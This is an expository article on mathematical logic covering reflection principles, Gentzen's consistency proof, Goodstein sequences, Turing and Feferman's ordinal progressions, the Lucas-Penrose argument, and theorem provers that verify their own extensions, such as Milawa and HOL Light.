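Brauer also does not extend his argument to uniform reflection. That would apparently require the reasoner to know that every number has a numeral, which would rule out the non-standard models. In separate work that Brauer mentions, Fischer argues that a conception of the natural numbers as an inductive structure can justify uniform reflection.

Cezary Cieśliński replaces truth with a predicate for what is believable to someone who accepts the theory. One of his rules allows the inference from "for every n, φ(n) is believable" to "the statement that φ(n) holds for all n is believable". With explicit reflection, this rule makes the instances of RFN(PA) believable, by an argument much like Łełyk and Nicolai's. In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) examine this approach as an epistemic account of implicit commitment. On this approach, the mathematician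 has a reason to accept Con(PA) as long as nothing counts against it, but she has no independent evidence that it is true.

Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". In his view, people who accept PA readily assume that there is a structure in which its axioms hold, or accept a theory of truth for it. They then put together an informal soundness proof, forget the extra assumptions and credit the result to PA alone. He also raises what he calls the overthinking objection, that a reasonable system might turn out to commit its users to everything. One of his examples is a system with infinitely many truth predicates T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which applies only to sentences whose own truth predicates have higher numbers. Its arithmetical theorems are all true, but adding uniform reflection for the system makes it inconsistent. Halbach grants that one could call the system unreasonable,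 and asks what makes it so.

The example counts against any argument for Con(PA) that would work equally well for every system someone might sensibly accept. It gives no reason to doubt PA itself, whose reflection principles are true if the ordinary natural numbers satisfy its axioms. Arguments that avoid the objection use something specific to PA, usually the belief that its axioms describe the natural numbers. A mathematician who believes this and is willing to reason about truth by induction can use the soundness argument with its assumptions made explicit.

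### Gentzen's proof as evidence

Gentzen proved PA consistent without using the notion of truth. He assigned each derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀. The ordinals continue the counting numbers, with ω coming after all the finite numbers, and ε₀ is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen then gave a procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating it would produce an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists below ε₀, so PA has no derivation of a contradiction.

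Ordinals below ε₀ have finite notations that can be coded as numbers, and PRA can carry out all of Gentzen's consistency proof except the claim that no infinite descending sequence of these ordinals exists. That claim is transfinite induction up to ε₀, which the proof needs only for quantifier-free formulas. EPFL's summary of the theorem describes the resulting system as neither weaker nor stronger than PA. It allows induction up to a larger ordinal than PA does, but PA allows induction for formulas with any number of quantifiers. Gentzen argued that his system avoids PA's questionable inferences and that its consistency is therefore less controversial. Alfred Tarski reportedly joked that the proof had increased his confidence in PA by an epsilon, meaning an arbitrarily small amount.

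The value of Gentzen's proof depends on what the reader doubts. Someone who is uneasy about induction for complicated formulas, but finds it clear that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever, gets a reason to believe Con(PA). A finitist in Tait's sense does not, since PRA cannot prove the transfinite induction that the proof uses, and neither does anyone who doubts PRA. In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson announced that he had found a contradiction in a small fragment of PRA. He withdrew the claim after Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found an error. He still regarded the consistency of PA as an open problem, and Gentzen's proof could not have settled it for him.

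PA proves transfinite induction up to each of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but not up to their limit, ε₀. To get from these cases to ε₀, a mathematician who already accepts PA has to infer that all the cases hold because PA proves each one. Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in 1968 that over PA, transfinite induction up to ε₀ for all arithmetical formulas is equivalent to the uniform reflection principle, RFN(PA). Gentzen's proof of Con(PA) needs this induction only for quantifier-free formulas. But if her only reason to accept that is that PA proves every case below ε₀, she is relying on reflection, and the proof gives her no independent reason to believe Con(PA). For that, she has to see in some other way, for example by thinking about the ordinals themselves, that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever.

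## Turing's and Feferman's progressions: repeating the extension

A mathematician who accepts RFN(PA) has moved from PA to PA+1. Her reason for trusting PA probably applies to PA+1 as well, so she can add RFN(PA+1) to get PA+2. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* explores the same intuition, that if accepting one theory commits a person to a second, the reasoning applies again to the second. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Alan Turing asked whether someone who continues like this past all the finite stages can eventually solve every problem of a certain kind.

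### What the first step adds: Goodstein sequences

PA+1 proves Con(PA), which is a coded statement about proofs. It also proves a theorem about ordinary numbers that PA does not prove. This theorem concerns Goodstein sequences, which Reuben Goodstein described in 1944.

To form such a sequence, write a number in base 2, with the exponents also in base 2. Then change the base from 2 to 3 and subtract 1, change the base from 3 to 4 and subtract 1, and so on. The sequence ends if it reaches 0. The sequence for 4 begins as follows.

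| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for a very long time. This sequence does reach 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits. The ordinals in the last column show why it ends. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. All these ordinals lie below ε₀, so the descent has to end, as in Gentzen's proof.

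Let G(n) be the sentence "the Goodstein sequence that starts from n reaches 0". PA proves G(n) for each particular n, because the ordinals assigned to the terms of that sequence all lie below some ordinal smaller than ε₀, and PA proves transfinite induction up to that ordinal. These proofs follow a single pattern that can be formalized in PA, so PA also proves ∀n □G(n), "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". Yet Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove ∀n G(n). The theory PA+1 has the axiom ∀n (□G(n) → G(n)), which together with ∀n □G(n) implies in one step that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0.

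### Successor stages, limit stages and codes for ordinals

After PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on comes the stage PA+ω, which combines them all. The general definition has three clauses:

- PA+0 is PA.
- At a successor stage, PA+(α+1) is PA+α together with RFN(PA+α).
- At a limit stage λ, which has no stage immediately before it, PA+λ has all the axioms of the stages before λ.

The limit stage PA+ω proves nothing that the earlier stages do not, because any proof in it uses only finitely many axioms and so is already a proof in PA+n for some finite n. But it gives the mathematician a single theory to reflect on. Adding RFN(PA+ω) gives PA+(ω+1), which proves that PA+ω is consistent.

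But to write down RFN(PA+ω), she needs an arithmetical formula for "provable in PA+ω", and this formula depends on a program that lists the axioms of PA+ω. The ordinal ω does not determine such a program, so she has to choose a computable code for ω, called an ordinal notation. Stephen Kleene's system, in the version that *Truth and Turing* describes, has a code for 0, and each code a has a successor code suc(a). If a program e outputs an increasing sequence of codes, one for each number, then lim(e) is a code for the limit of that sequence. Kleene called the set of all such codes O.

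Every infinite ordinal that has a code has many codes. One program for ω might output the codes of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, while another outputs only the codes of even numbers. The choice makes no difference to the theorems at stage ω, but it can at stage ω+1. Turing explains that the axioms collected at ω are essentially the same under two codes, but the procedures for writing them down are generally quite different. The reflection axioms added at stage ω+1 refer to the procedure, so they differ too and may have different consequences.

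No general method can recognise the genuine codes. Turing argued that if there were one, a machine could use it to list all the genuine codes, and one could then build a genuine code that was missing from the list, for an ordinal larger than any on it. Turing called his scheme an "ordinal logic", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) defines as a uniform effective means of associating a formal system with each effective representation of an ordinal. He hoped that the only non-mechanical steps in a proof would be judgments that particular codes are genuine. He also considered ranking theorems by "depth", the size of the ordinal needed to prove them.

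### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that the progression reaches every true universal sentence ("for all n, F(n)", where F is checkable) at stage ω+1 under a suitable code. His base system was P, a version of *Principia Mathematica*, and he added local reflection at each step. The argument also works for PA with only a consistency statement added at each step. T_a denotes the theory at code a.

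Take Goldbach's conjecture as the example, with P(n) as its claim about the number n.

1. Design a program e that, given n, checks P(0), P(1), ..., P(n). If all of them hold, e outputs the standard code for the number n. If one fails, e outputs suc(c), where c is lim(e), the code built from e itself. A standard theorem of computability lets a program refer to its own code in this way.
2. The axioms of T_c are those of all the theories whose codes e outputs.
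3. Suppose the conjecture is false. Then e at some point outputs suc(c), so T_c includes the axioms of the theory at suc(c). One of these is Con(T_c). So T_c proves its own consistency and, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then T_c is inconsistent".
5. The theory at suc(c) has Con(T_c) as an axiom. It therefore proves Goldbach's conjecture.

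If the conjecture is true, e outputs the codes of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so c is a genuine code for ω and suc(c) is a genuine code for ω+1. In Turing's original version, the program that finds a counterexample outputs a code that is its own successor, which has the same effect.

The five steps don't assume that the conjecture is true, so the theory at suc(c) proves it either way. But if the conjecture is false, suc(c) is not a genuine code and its theory is inconsistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory*, if the axioms of the base theory are true, then the theory at every genuine code is true too. The mathematician can rely on the proof in step 5 once she knows that c is genuine, but to know that, she has to know that e never finds a counterexample, which means knowing that Goldbach's conjecture is true.

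Turing himself wrote that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value". His example was Fermat's last theorem, which was still unproved. If it was true, one could prove it in his progression, but only by assuming its truth when accepting a code for an ordinal as genuine. The completeness theorem also undermines the use of ordinals to measure a sentence's depth, since every true universal sentence is already provable at ω+1 under some code. Turing showed more generally that with almost any reasonable system of codes, a progression cannot both be complete and have theorems that depend only on the ordinal.

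### Feferman's theorem and its sharper form

Turing expected his progression to prove every true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that ...", with a condition that a machine can check, but he could not prove that it does. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that repeatedly adding local reflection is not enough. Goodstein's theorem, ∀n G(n), has this form and can serve as a counterexample for the progression that starts from PA. Suppose some stage adds the axiom □φ → φ. If the theory at that stage already proves φ, the axiom adds nothing. If it does not, the axiom follows from ¬□φ, a true universal sentence saying "no number codes a proof of φ". A progression by local reflection along genuine codes therefore proves only what follows from PA and true universal sentences. Goodstein's theorem does not follow from these, because PA with true universal sentences added still cannot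 prove that a function growing as fast as the lengths of Goodstein sequences is defined everywhere.

This argument fails with uniform reflection. In ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), the theory may prove φ(x) for some values of x and not others, and no single universal sentence need cover every case. Feferman proved that a progression by uniform reflection is complete for arithmetic, meaning that for every true arithmetical sentence φ, the theory at some genuine code proves φ. Fenstad (1968) describes the method as a way of closing the gap between Gödel's theorem, that no mechanically listable set of axioms yields all arithmetical truths, and Tarski's theorem on truth.

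Feferman's proof is very intricate. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give a much shorter one in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024). Instead of Kleene's codes, they index the stages by any computable order L that PA proves to be linear. They also use ACA₀, a theory that extends arithmetic with the sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas and proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA.

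1. Given φ, they construct a computable tree whose infinite branches would each provide a complete refutation of φ. So φ is true exactly when the tree has no infinite branch. They arrange the nodes of the tree in a line, L, so that L has an endless descent exactly when the tree has an infinite branch. ACA₀ proves that φ is equivalent to "L is well-ordered", meaning that every non-empty set of elements of L has a least element.
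2. It follows that PA together with transfinite induction along L proves φ.
3. The progression that runs along L, with one more stage on top, proves transfinite induction along L.

The third step uses Löb's theorem. Let θ be the claim that the theory at each stage a proves induction up to every earlier stage b. By Löb's theorem, we can prove θ in PA by deriving it there from the assumption that PA proves θ. Under that assumption, for any b below a, PA proves that the theory at b proves induction up to every c below b. The theory at a has uniform reflection for the theory at b, so it proves that induction holds up to every c below b. Induction up to b follows easily.

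This derivation works for any computable order that PA proves is linear, even if it is not well-ordered. If φ is false, L contains an infinite descending sequence of stages, each with reflection for the ones below it, and the theory at the top still proves φ. Such sequences also appear in the theory of agents that approve their successors.

Feferman's construction needed ordinals up to about ω^(ω^(ω+1)), whereas Pakhomov and colleagues find bounds that depend on how many alternating groups of quantifiers, beginning with "for all", stand at the front of a sentence. A universal sentence has one group and Goodstein's theorem has two. Uniform reflection proves each true sentence with 2n+1 groups along some suitable order of length ω^n + 1, so every arithmetical truth appears before stage ω^ω. Pakhomov and colleagues also show that this bound is sharp, since some true sentence with 2n groups has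 no proof along any order of length ω^n or less. For Kleene's codes they obtain the bound ω^(n+1) + 1, which for universal sentences is Turing's ω+1.

Pakhomov and colleagues call the existence of any such bound a negative result. Under artificial codes, even very strong sentences appear early in the progression, so the smallest ordinal at which it proves a theorem doesn't measure the theorem's strength. They note that with natural codes, the number of steps a theory needs does reflect its strength.

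### Why completeness gives no method

Suppose an agent wants to know whether an arithmetical sentence φ is true. It can compute one order for φ and another for ¬φ. Repeating the extension along the first order gives a theory that proves φ, and repeating it along the second gives one that proves ¬φ, but only one of the orders is a well-order. To choose between the proofs, the agent has to find out which order is the well-order, which is equivalent to finding out whether φ is true.

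The agent could instead try to fix one path through Kleene's codes and follow it for every question. Feferman proved that some paths yield every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the set of arithmetical truths, and that Feferman himself stressed that his results had limited epistemic significance.

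Turing distinguished between ingenuity and intuition. A reasoner uses ingenuity to arrange the steps of a proof, and an exhaustive search can replace it if time does not matter. Intuition produces judgments that do not result from conscious reasoning, and Turing thought that recognizing genuine codes requires it. His ordinal logics isolate the points where a reasoner needs intuition, but do not supply it.

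### Stages that the reasoner has proved well-founded

Georg Kreisel proposed a restriction that removes artificial codes. The reasoner may move to the theory at code a only after proving, in a theory she has already reached, that a is a genuine code. Logicians call such a progression autonomous. This restriction blocks Turing's shortcut to Goldbach's conjecture, because proving that c is genuine would already require proving that the program never finds a counterexample.

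Kreisel was interested in predicativism, the view that one may accept the natural numbers as given but must build up sets without defining any set by reference to a totality that includes it. The predicativist starts from a theory with variables for sets, such as ACA₀, because "a is genuine" requires induction up to a to hold for every set of numbers. Let S_a be the theory that uniform reflection produces at code a. In the 1960s, Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently determined that the autonomous process reaches every ordinal below an ordinal called Γ₀, but that no finite series of steps reaches Γ₀ itself.

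The definition of Γ₀ uses Oswald Veblen's hierarchy of functions φ_α. The first function is φ₀(β) = ω^β. The next, φ₁, lists the ordinals that φ₀ leaves unchanged, starting with ε₀, and each later function lists the ordinals that all the earlier functions leave unchanged. Let γ₀ = 1 and γ_(n+1) = φ_(γ_n)(0), so that each ordinal is the index of the function that produces the next. Then γ₁ is ε₀, γ₂ is φ_(ε₀)(0), and Γ₀ is the limit of the sequence.

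The strength of a progression also depends on its starting language. Halbach records a result, which he tentatively attributes to Feferman, that the autonomous progression of uniform reflection over PA has only the arithmetical strength of theories with finitely many levels of truth predicates. If the reasoner adds a truth predicate at each stage, she gets all the levels below Γ₀.

Many logicians treat Γ₀ as the exact limit of predicative reasoning. In *Predicativity beyond Gamma_0*, first posted in 2005, Weaver argues that no coherent philosophical position accepts every ordinal below Γ₀ but not Γ₀ itself. One of his objections is that each step requires more induction than the reasoner has proved. She has proved induction up to a only for sets. To infer that S_a is sound, she needs induction for the property "all theorems of S_b are true", and a predicativist is not justified in assuming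 that this property defines a set.

His other objection grants her the step and asks why she stops. At each stage she uses a rule:

- From a proof that a is genuine and a proof that S_a proves A(n), infer A(n).

If she understands why the rule is valid, she should also accept the general statement:

- For all a and n, if a is genuine and S_a proves A(n), then A(n).

With this statement she can prove that a code for Γ₀ is genuine. The difference between the two is the one between reflection as a rule and reflection as an axiom. Weaver also makes the point without mentioning provability. The argument from γ_n to γ_(n+1) is essentially the same for every n, so a person who understands it and accepts ordinary induction should conclude that it works for all n, and so reach the limit.

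Kreisel first answered that the general statement relies on the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver replies that the rule relies on it just as much. In Weaver's reconstruction of Kreisel's second answer, the proof for each γ_(n+1) uses sets that become available only after the previous step, so the reasoner cannot survey all the proofs at once. But by the same reasoning she would have to stop much earlier, since even the first limit stage requires her to see that infinitely many steps are possible before carrying them out. Kreisel later suggested that she might extract the soundness of S_a from the particular derivation that shows a to be genuine, though he left the details open. Feferman then proposed systems that do not mention ordinals, but Weaver says that Feferman never explained why someone entitled to the rule should not accept the general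 statement.

The objection is convincing for a reasoner who accepts the rule because she sees why it is valid. It does not apply to a machine that merely has the rule in its program, which can follow the rule forever and stay below Γ₀ without inconsistency. But a designer of the machine who believes the rule is sound has reason to accept Γ₀. Weaver's reasoning also extends to any other precisely specified limit, since a person who recognises all the steps below it as valid can usually go beyond it. He argues that predicative reasoning reaches a much larger ordinal, the small Veblen ordinal, and probably others beyond that.

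### Lucas, Penrose and the knowledge that a machine is sound

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this ability to go further distinguishes people from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. If a machine lists the theorems of a consistent theory F containing PA, then F does not prove its Gödel sentence. Lucas and Penrose claim that a human mathematician can see that this sentence is true, and so can do something the machine cannot.

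The usual reply is that she first has to know that F is consistent. Otherwise she can prove only the conditional "if F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true", which F also proves. She may well know that PA is consistent, but another machine might list the consequences of PA together with Goldbach's conjecture. If PA is sound, this theory is consistent exactly when the conjecture is true, because PA can refute a false universal sentence by calculation. Someone who could tell for every such machine whether its Gödel sentence is true could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture by examining this one, and no mathematician has that ability.

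Lucas answered that anyone who offers a machine as a model of the human mind has to vouch for its consistency, since an inconsistent machine would prove everything. But a mechanist can hold that some machine matches human mathematical ability without knowing which one, or without being able to show that it is consistent. And if the mechanist does vouch for F's consistency, Lucas learns Con(F) from the mechanist, and a machine given Con(F) as a new axiom would also prove the Gödel sentence.

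Penrose's later version is meant to work without outside information. Suppose a mathematician knows that her own methods are sound, and that F captures them all. She can then conclude that F is sound and assert its Gödel sentence, which F cannot prove, so F does not capture all her methods. David Chalmers objected in 1995 that assuming she knows her own methods are sound leads to a contradiction by itself. By Löb's theorem, a theory with reflection for itself as an axiom is inconsistent, so the contradiction may show that she lacks this knowledge rather than that she is not a machine.

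Lucas also considered a machine with a built-in operation for adding Gödel sentences repeatedly, and replied that this machine has its own Gödel sentence. The contest between person and machine then continues into the transfinite, where each needs codes for larger and larger ordinals. I. J. Good objected in the 1960s that people have no general method for producing these codes either. Turing's diagonal argument implies that no machine recognises all the genuine codes, but nobody has shown that people can. Turing wrote that intuitive judgments are "often but by no means invariably correct". He also thought it "most unsound" to base metamathematical arguments on his own progression, which began from the system P, because nobody knew whether all the number-theoretic theorems of P were true.

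## Theorem provers that accept new rules and verify themselves

A theorem prover is a program that helps people construct formal proofs and then checks them. Users often want to add new rules, usually to shorten proofs rather than to strengthen the logic, because a proof written in the original rules can be too long to construct or check. Some provers accept a new rule once they have checked a proof that the rule is safe, and a prover called Milawa has replaced its own proof checker ten times in this way.

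### A kernel that every theorem passes through

In the mid-1970s Robin Milner and his assistants in Edinburgh built a prover called LCF, short for "Logic of Computable Functions". They wrote its rules in a programming language called ML, which lets a programmer define a type of data that only certain functions can create. Theorems in LCF have such a type, and the only functions that create them are the primitive rules of the logic. One of these functions takes the theorems φ → ψ and φ and returns the theorem ψ. The code for these functions is called the kernel. A program can construct any formula, but it can turn the formula into a theorem only by calling the kernel.

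Users extend an LCF-style prover by writing derived rules, which are programs that call the primitive rules, perhaps thousands of times. A mistake in a derived rule can make it fail or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a false theorem if the kernel and ML work correctly. Users therefore don't need to prove anything about the programs they add. The kernel can be very small. HOL, a descendant of LCF that engineers use to verify hardware, has eight primitive rules, and the kernel of a later version, HOL Light, has about 400 lines.

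The disadvantage is that a derived rule has to carry out every proof in full, even where a faster program could determine that the result is correct. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, discusses two alternatives. The supplier of a prover can add the faster program to the kernel, but in Harrison's experience, additions that seem obviously sound are often unsound. The user can instead prove inside the existing prover that the faster program is correct, and then install it.

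### Shortcuts that add no theorems

Harrison calls this second method computational reflection. In a 1-consistent theory, it shortens proofs without strengthening the logic, because it uses reflection only as a rule that infers φ from a proof of □φ, not as an axiom.

A small logic that Stanisław Leśniewski studied in 1929 shows how it works. Its formulas contain only variables and the symbol ≡ for "if and only if". Leśniewski showed that a formula is provable in this logic exactly when each variable in it occurs an even number of times. For example, p ≡ (q ≡ (p ≡ q)) is provable because p and q each occur twice. Proving this formula from the axioms means rearranging it step by step, while counting the variables takes a single pass. A prover that can reason about this logic can use the count as follows:

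1. Prove once, for all formulas x, that if every variable in x occurs an even number of times, then x is provable.
2. For a particular formula φ, count the variables and find that the condition holds.
3. Conclude □φ from 1 and 2, and then infer φ by the reflection rule.

After the first step, each new formula costs only a count.

In step 3, □ refers to proofs that use only the original rules. If a single provability formula satisfying D1, D2 and D3 also covered proofs that use the reflection rule, the theory would prove □□φ → □φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem it would then prove □φ, and the reflection rule would give φ, so the theory would prove every sentence.

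The developers of Nuprl, a prover for constructive mathematics, proposed two ways to avoid this. The first, from 1986, was an infinite series of logics, each with a rule about provability in the one below. The second, from 1990, was a single logic in which every use of the rule has a number, and uses inside a formalized proof must have lower numbers. Harrison knew of no practical application of either.

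### From Davis and Schwartz to metafunctions

Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz were among the first to argue for verified extensions. They objected in 1979 that LCF only combines existing rules, so that "no really new inference rule can be adjoined". They expected verified rules to make many important theorems much easier to prove, and gave the example of an "algebra" rule that proves any algebraic identity in a single step. Harrison replies that they counted inferences and ignored how much computation each one takes, which can be a lot even when the prover records only one step.

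Robert Boyer and J Moore put the idea into practice in 1981 in their prover NQTHM. They called the added programs metafunctions. A metafunction takes a coded formula and returns a simpler one. Their example cancels terms that appear on both sides of an equation. Before NQTHM installs a metafunction fn, it has to prove that fn always terminates and that, for every formula F and every assignment A of values to its variables,

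fn(F) is a formula, and MEANING(A, F) = MEANING(A, fn(F)).

MEANING is an ordinary recursive function that computes the value of a coded expression. Boyer and Moore's condition therefore concerns the values of formulas, not their provability. One of them took about a day to prove the cancellation function correct.

After proving this, NQTHM runs a compiled version of fn. But the proof is about a mathematical function, and the computer runs a program in INTERLISP, a dialect of Lisp. Integers in INTERLISP had a maximum size, and a calculation that exceeded it gave a wrong result without warning. So Boyer and Moore wrote an addition function that fails when a number becomes too large. Harrison describes their treatment of the difference between the two languages as careful but informal.

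### How often are full proofs too long?

Some theorems have no proof short enough to write down. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence φ that is equivalent to "every proof of φ is longer than f(⌜φ⌝)". If φ had a proof within this length, φ would be false, and a sound theory would not prove it. So φ is true, and every proof of it is longer than f(⌜φ⌝). The theory does prove φ, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs within that length, and φ can be proved by checking that each one fails.

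Harrison asks whether such a theorem is likely to come up in ordinary mathematics or in checking hardware and software. In 1995 he knew of no example. He also points out that the same construction applies to a prover with a reflection rule, so that prover also has theorems whose proofs are all too long.

Harrison also gives practical reasons for keeping the LCF design. Most of the work in automated proof is search, which a program can do without the kernel, passing it only the finished proof. To test a difficult case, he implemented binary decision diagrams, a data structure for checking large logical formulas, as a derived rule in HOL. This version was about 40 times slower than a direct implementation in ML, a slowdown he considered significant but not prohibitive. Reflection is most useful for programs of this kind, but they rely on arrays and shared data, which make them hard to verify.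 When Harrison wrote, NQTHM was the only major prover that had used reflection, and few of its users took advantage of it.

Others disagreed about how strict a prover should be. Pollack (1995) took part in a mailing-list discussion of reflection in which David McAllester described the "LCF suffices" position. This position requires a system to generate and check a full proof in the base logic before accepting a theorem. Milawa later provided evidence that this can be impractical, at least for one kind of logic.

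### Milawa's ten switches

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a prover that Jared Davis designed to extend itself from a small kernel. Milawa's logic deals with recursive functions on numbers, symbols and pairs, and has induction up to ε₀. The kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp and starts with a checker, C₁, that accepts only proofs written out in the primitive rules.

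A command called "switch" replaces the current checker with a new one, C. It works as a gate, because it refuses the change unless the current checker has already accepted a proof of a statement called the fidelity claim:

For every x that C accepts as a proof of a formula, C₁ accepts some p as a proof of the same formula.

The rule that takes A ∨ B to B ∨ A shows how a user can prove such a claim. C₁ has no such rule, but it accepts ¬A ∨ A for any A, and it has a rule called cut, which takes A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C to B ∨ C. The derivation has three lines:

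1. A ∨ B, given.
2. ¬A ∨ A, which C₁ accepts without premises.
3. B ∨ A, from 1 and 2 by cut, with A in place of C.

Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of A ∨ B and adds the other two lines. He then proved that C₁ accepts the result whenever it accepts the original proof. A new checker can accept the step from A ∨ B to B ∨ A as a single line, since there is always a longer proof that C₁ accepts. The second checker, C₂, has 26 new rules of this kind.

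The proof of the fidelity claim for C₂, which could use only primitive rules, includes 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Verifying the whole prover this way would have required proofs too large to construct, so Davis introduced a series of intermediate checkers. C₂ checked the proof for C₃, C₃ checked the proof for C₄, and so on up to level 11. The checker at that level is a complete theorem prover that can apply a series of proof-search methods as one step.

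Davis and Myreen show the effect by constructing a proof of the same result at each level:

| Level | Main addition | Size of proof (million Lisp pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules only | Construction failed | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | Equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 7 | Full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
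| 9 | Unconditional rewriting | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The attempt at level 1 used more than 25 gigabytes of memory before it failed. This is some evidence against the view that LCF suffices, but it does not show that the same proof would fail in HOL. Davis and Myreen note that proofs in higher-order logics such as HOL's are probably much shorter. An LCF-style prover can also discard each intermediate step after using it, while Milawa has to keep the whole proof. Milawa's complete series of extensions involves 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and the proofs take up 8.4 gigabytes.

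Gödel's theorem does not prevent any of this, because every fidelity claim is about how a new checker compares with C₁, not about whether C₁ proves only truths or is even consistent. If the logic is 1-consistent, C₁ could in principle have proved every formula that the level 11 checker accepts.

1-consistency is necessary here, as it is for the reflection rule. If a kernel like Milawa's used the theory U, which is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, a user could prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything. The kernel would then switch to this checker and accept 0=1. Milawa's users therefore need some reason to trust its original logic before they can rely on a switch.

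### Verifying the kernel and the machine code

Davis and Myreen provide that reason with a separate prover, HOL4. They divide the question of whether Milawa is trustworthy into three parts:

- whether its logic is sound;
- whether the source code of the kernel implements the logic;
- whether the program that runs the source code, called the runtime, does so correctly.

To verify the logic, they defined in HOL4 what it means for a Milawa formula to be true, and proved that each of the 13 inference rules preserves truth. The most interesting case was the induction rule, which required the fact that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ descends forever. Gentzen had also used this fact to prove PA consistent. HOL4's logic is strong enough to prove this fact.

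The runtime is usually the largest part of what a user has to trust. Distributions of Common Lisp and of OCaml, a relative of ML, contain roughly 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, whereas the critical part of an LCF-style prover has at most a few thousand lines. Myreen and Davis therefore built Jitawa, a smaller Lisp runtime of 8,200 x86 machine instructions, and verified it in HOL4. Jitawa takes five days to run all of Milawa's extensions, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system.

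They derived a single theorem in HOL4 from these results: when Milawa's kernel runs on Jitawa, it accepts only statements that are true according to the semantics of its logic, whatever switches the user makes. In particular, it never accepts the statement that true equals false.

The theorem still depends on several things that HOL4 did not verify. The processor has to behave like the mathematical model of the x86 instructions. The roughly 200 lines of C and 200 lines of assembly that start the program have to work correctly, as does the operating system, which handles input and output. A reader also has to trust HOL4. Milawa's user interface lets users skip proofs or add arbitrary axioms for convenience, but it does not need to be correct because the verified kernel checks the finished proofs independently.

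### Proving HOL consistent in HOL

Milawa's designers could use a stronger prover to verify its logic. In 2006, Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, tried to verify HOL Light in HOL Light itself. By Gödel's theorem, he could not expect to prove the consistency of the whole logic without an extra assumption. He proved two related results instead:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
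- HOL with an additional axiom, I, proves that HOL is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals, the basic objects of the logic. Without it, one can interpret the individuals as a set with one element. Every type that HOL builds from individuals and truth values is then finite, and the whole system of types fits inside any infinite set. Full HOL has infinite sets, so it can describe this interpretation and prove that all the rules are sound for it.

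With the axiom of infinity, the individuals must form an infinite set, such as the natural numbers ℕ. HOL's types then include the set of all subsets of ℕ, the set of all subsets of that set, and so on. HOL cannot prove that there is a set large enough to contain all of these levels. Axiom I provides one by asserting that there is a set larger than ℕ that is also larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set. Most mathematicians would accept this axiom because standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

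Harrison was mainly worried about programming errors, and nearly all the errors people had found in HOL provers concerned the renaming of variables. Renaming errors lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the first result is enough to rule them out in the code it models, even though it covers only the logic without that axiom.

There is still a risk of circularity, because an error in HOL Light could have let it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison considers it unlikely that an error nobody had noticed elsewhere would appear in this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but a very different internal design. Checking a proof in both systems guards against errors in one program, but not against a mistake common to both logics.

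Harrison's model left out the rules that let users define new constants and types. It also described the OCaml code only approximately. For example, OCaml programs could change strings after creating them, and could use this to interfere with the kernel's protected data. In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended the proof to the missing rules and to an implementation in CakeML, a language similar to ML. Kumar (2016) designed a verified kernel to run inside a verified CakeML system, which also reduces the need to trust the compiler. Researchers later used HOL with similar added axioms to model agents that approve successors.

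### Normalisation in Rocq, and Lean4Lean

In the Rocq prover, which was called Coq until 2025, a proof is a program and the statement it proves is the program's type, so checking a proof means checking that the program has that type. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), part of the project now called MetaRocq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for most of Rocq's logic, leaving out features such as the module system. They wrote both the checker and its correctness proof in Coq.

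To decide whether two types are equal, the checker simplifies the expressions in them until no further simplification is possible. The checker is only guaranteed to finish if this process always ends, a property called normalisation. Normalisation implies that the logic is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would be a program of type "False", and simplifying it would eventually produce a basic value of that type, but "False" has no values. If Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove normalisation for its whole logic either. Sozeau and colleagues therefore assumed normalisation as an axiom. They describe this as replacing a trusted code base with a trusted theory base, because users have to trust a mathematical statement about the logic instead of thousands of lines of checking code.

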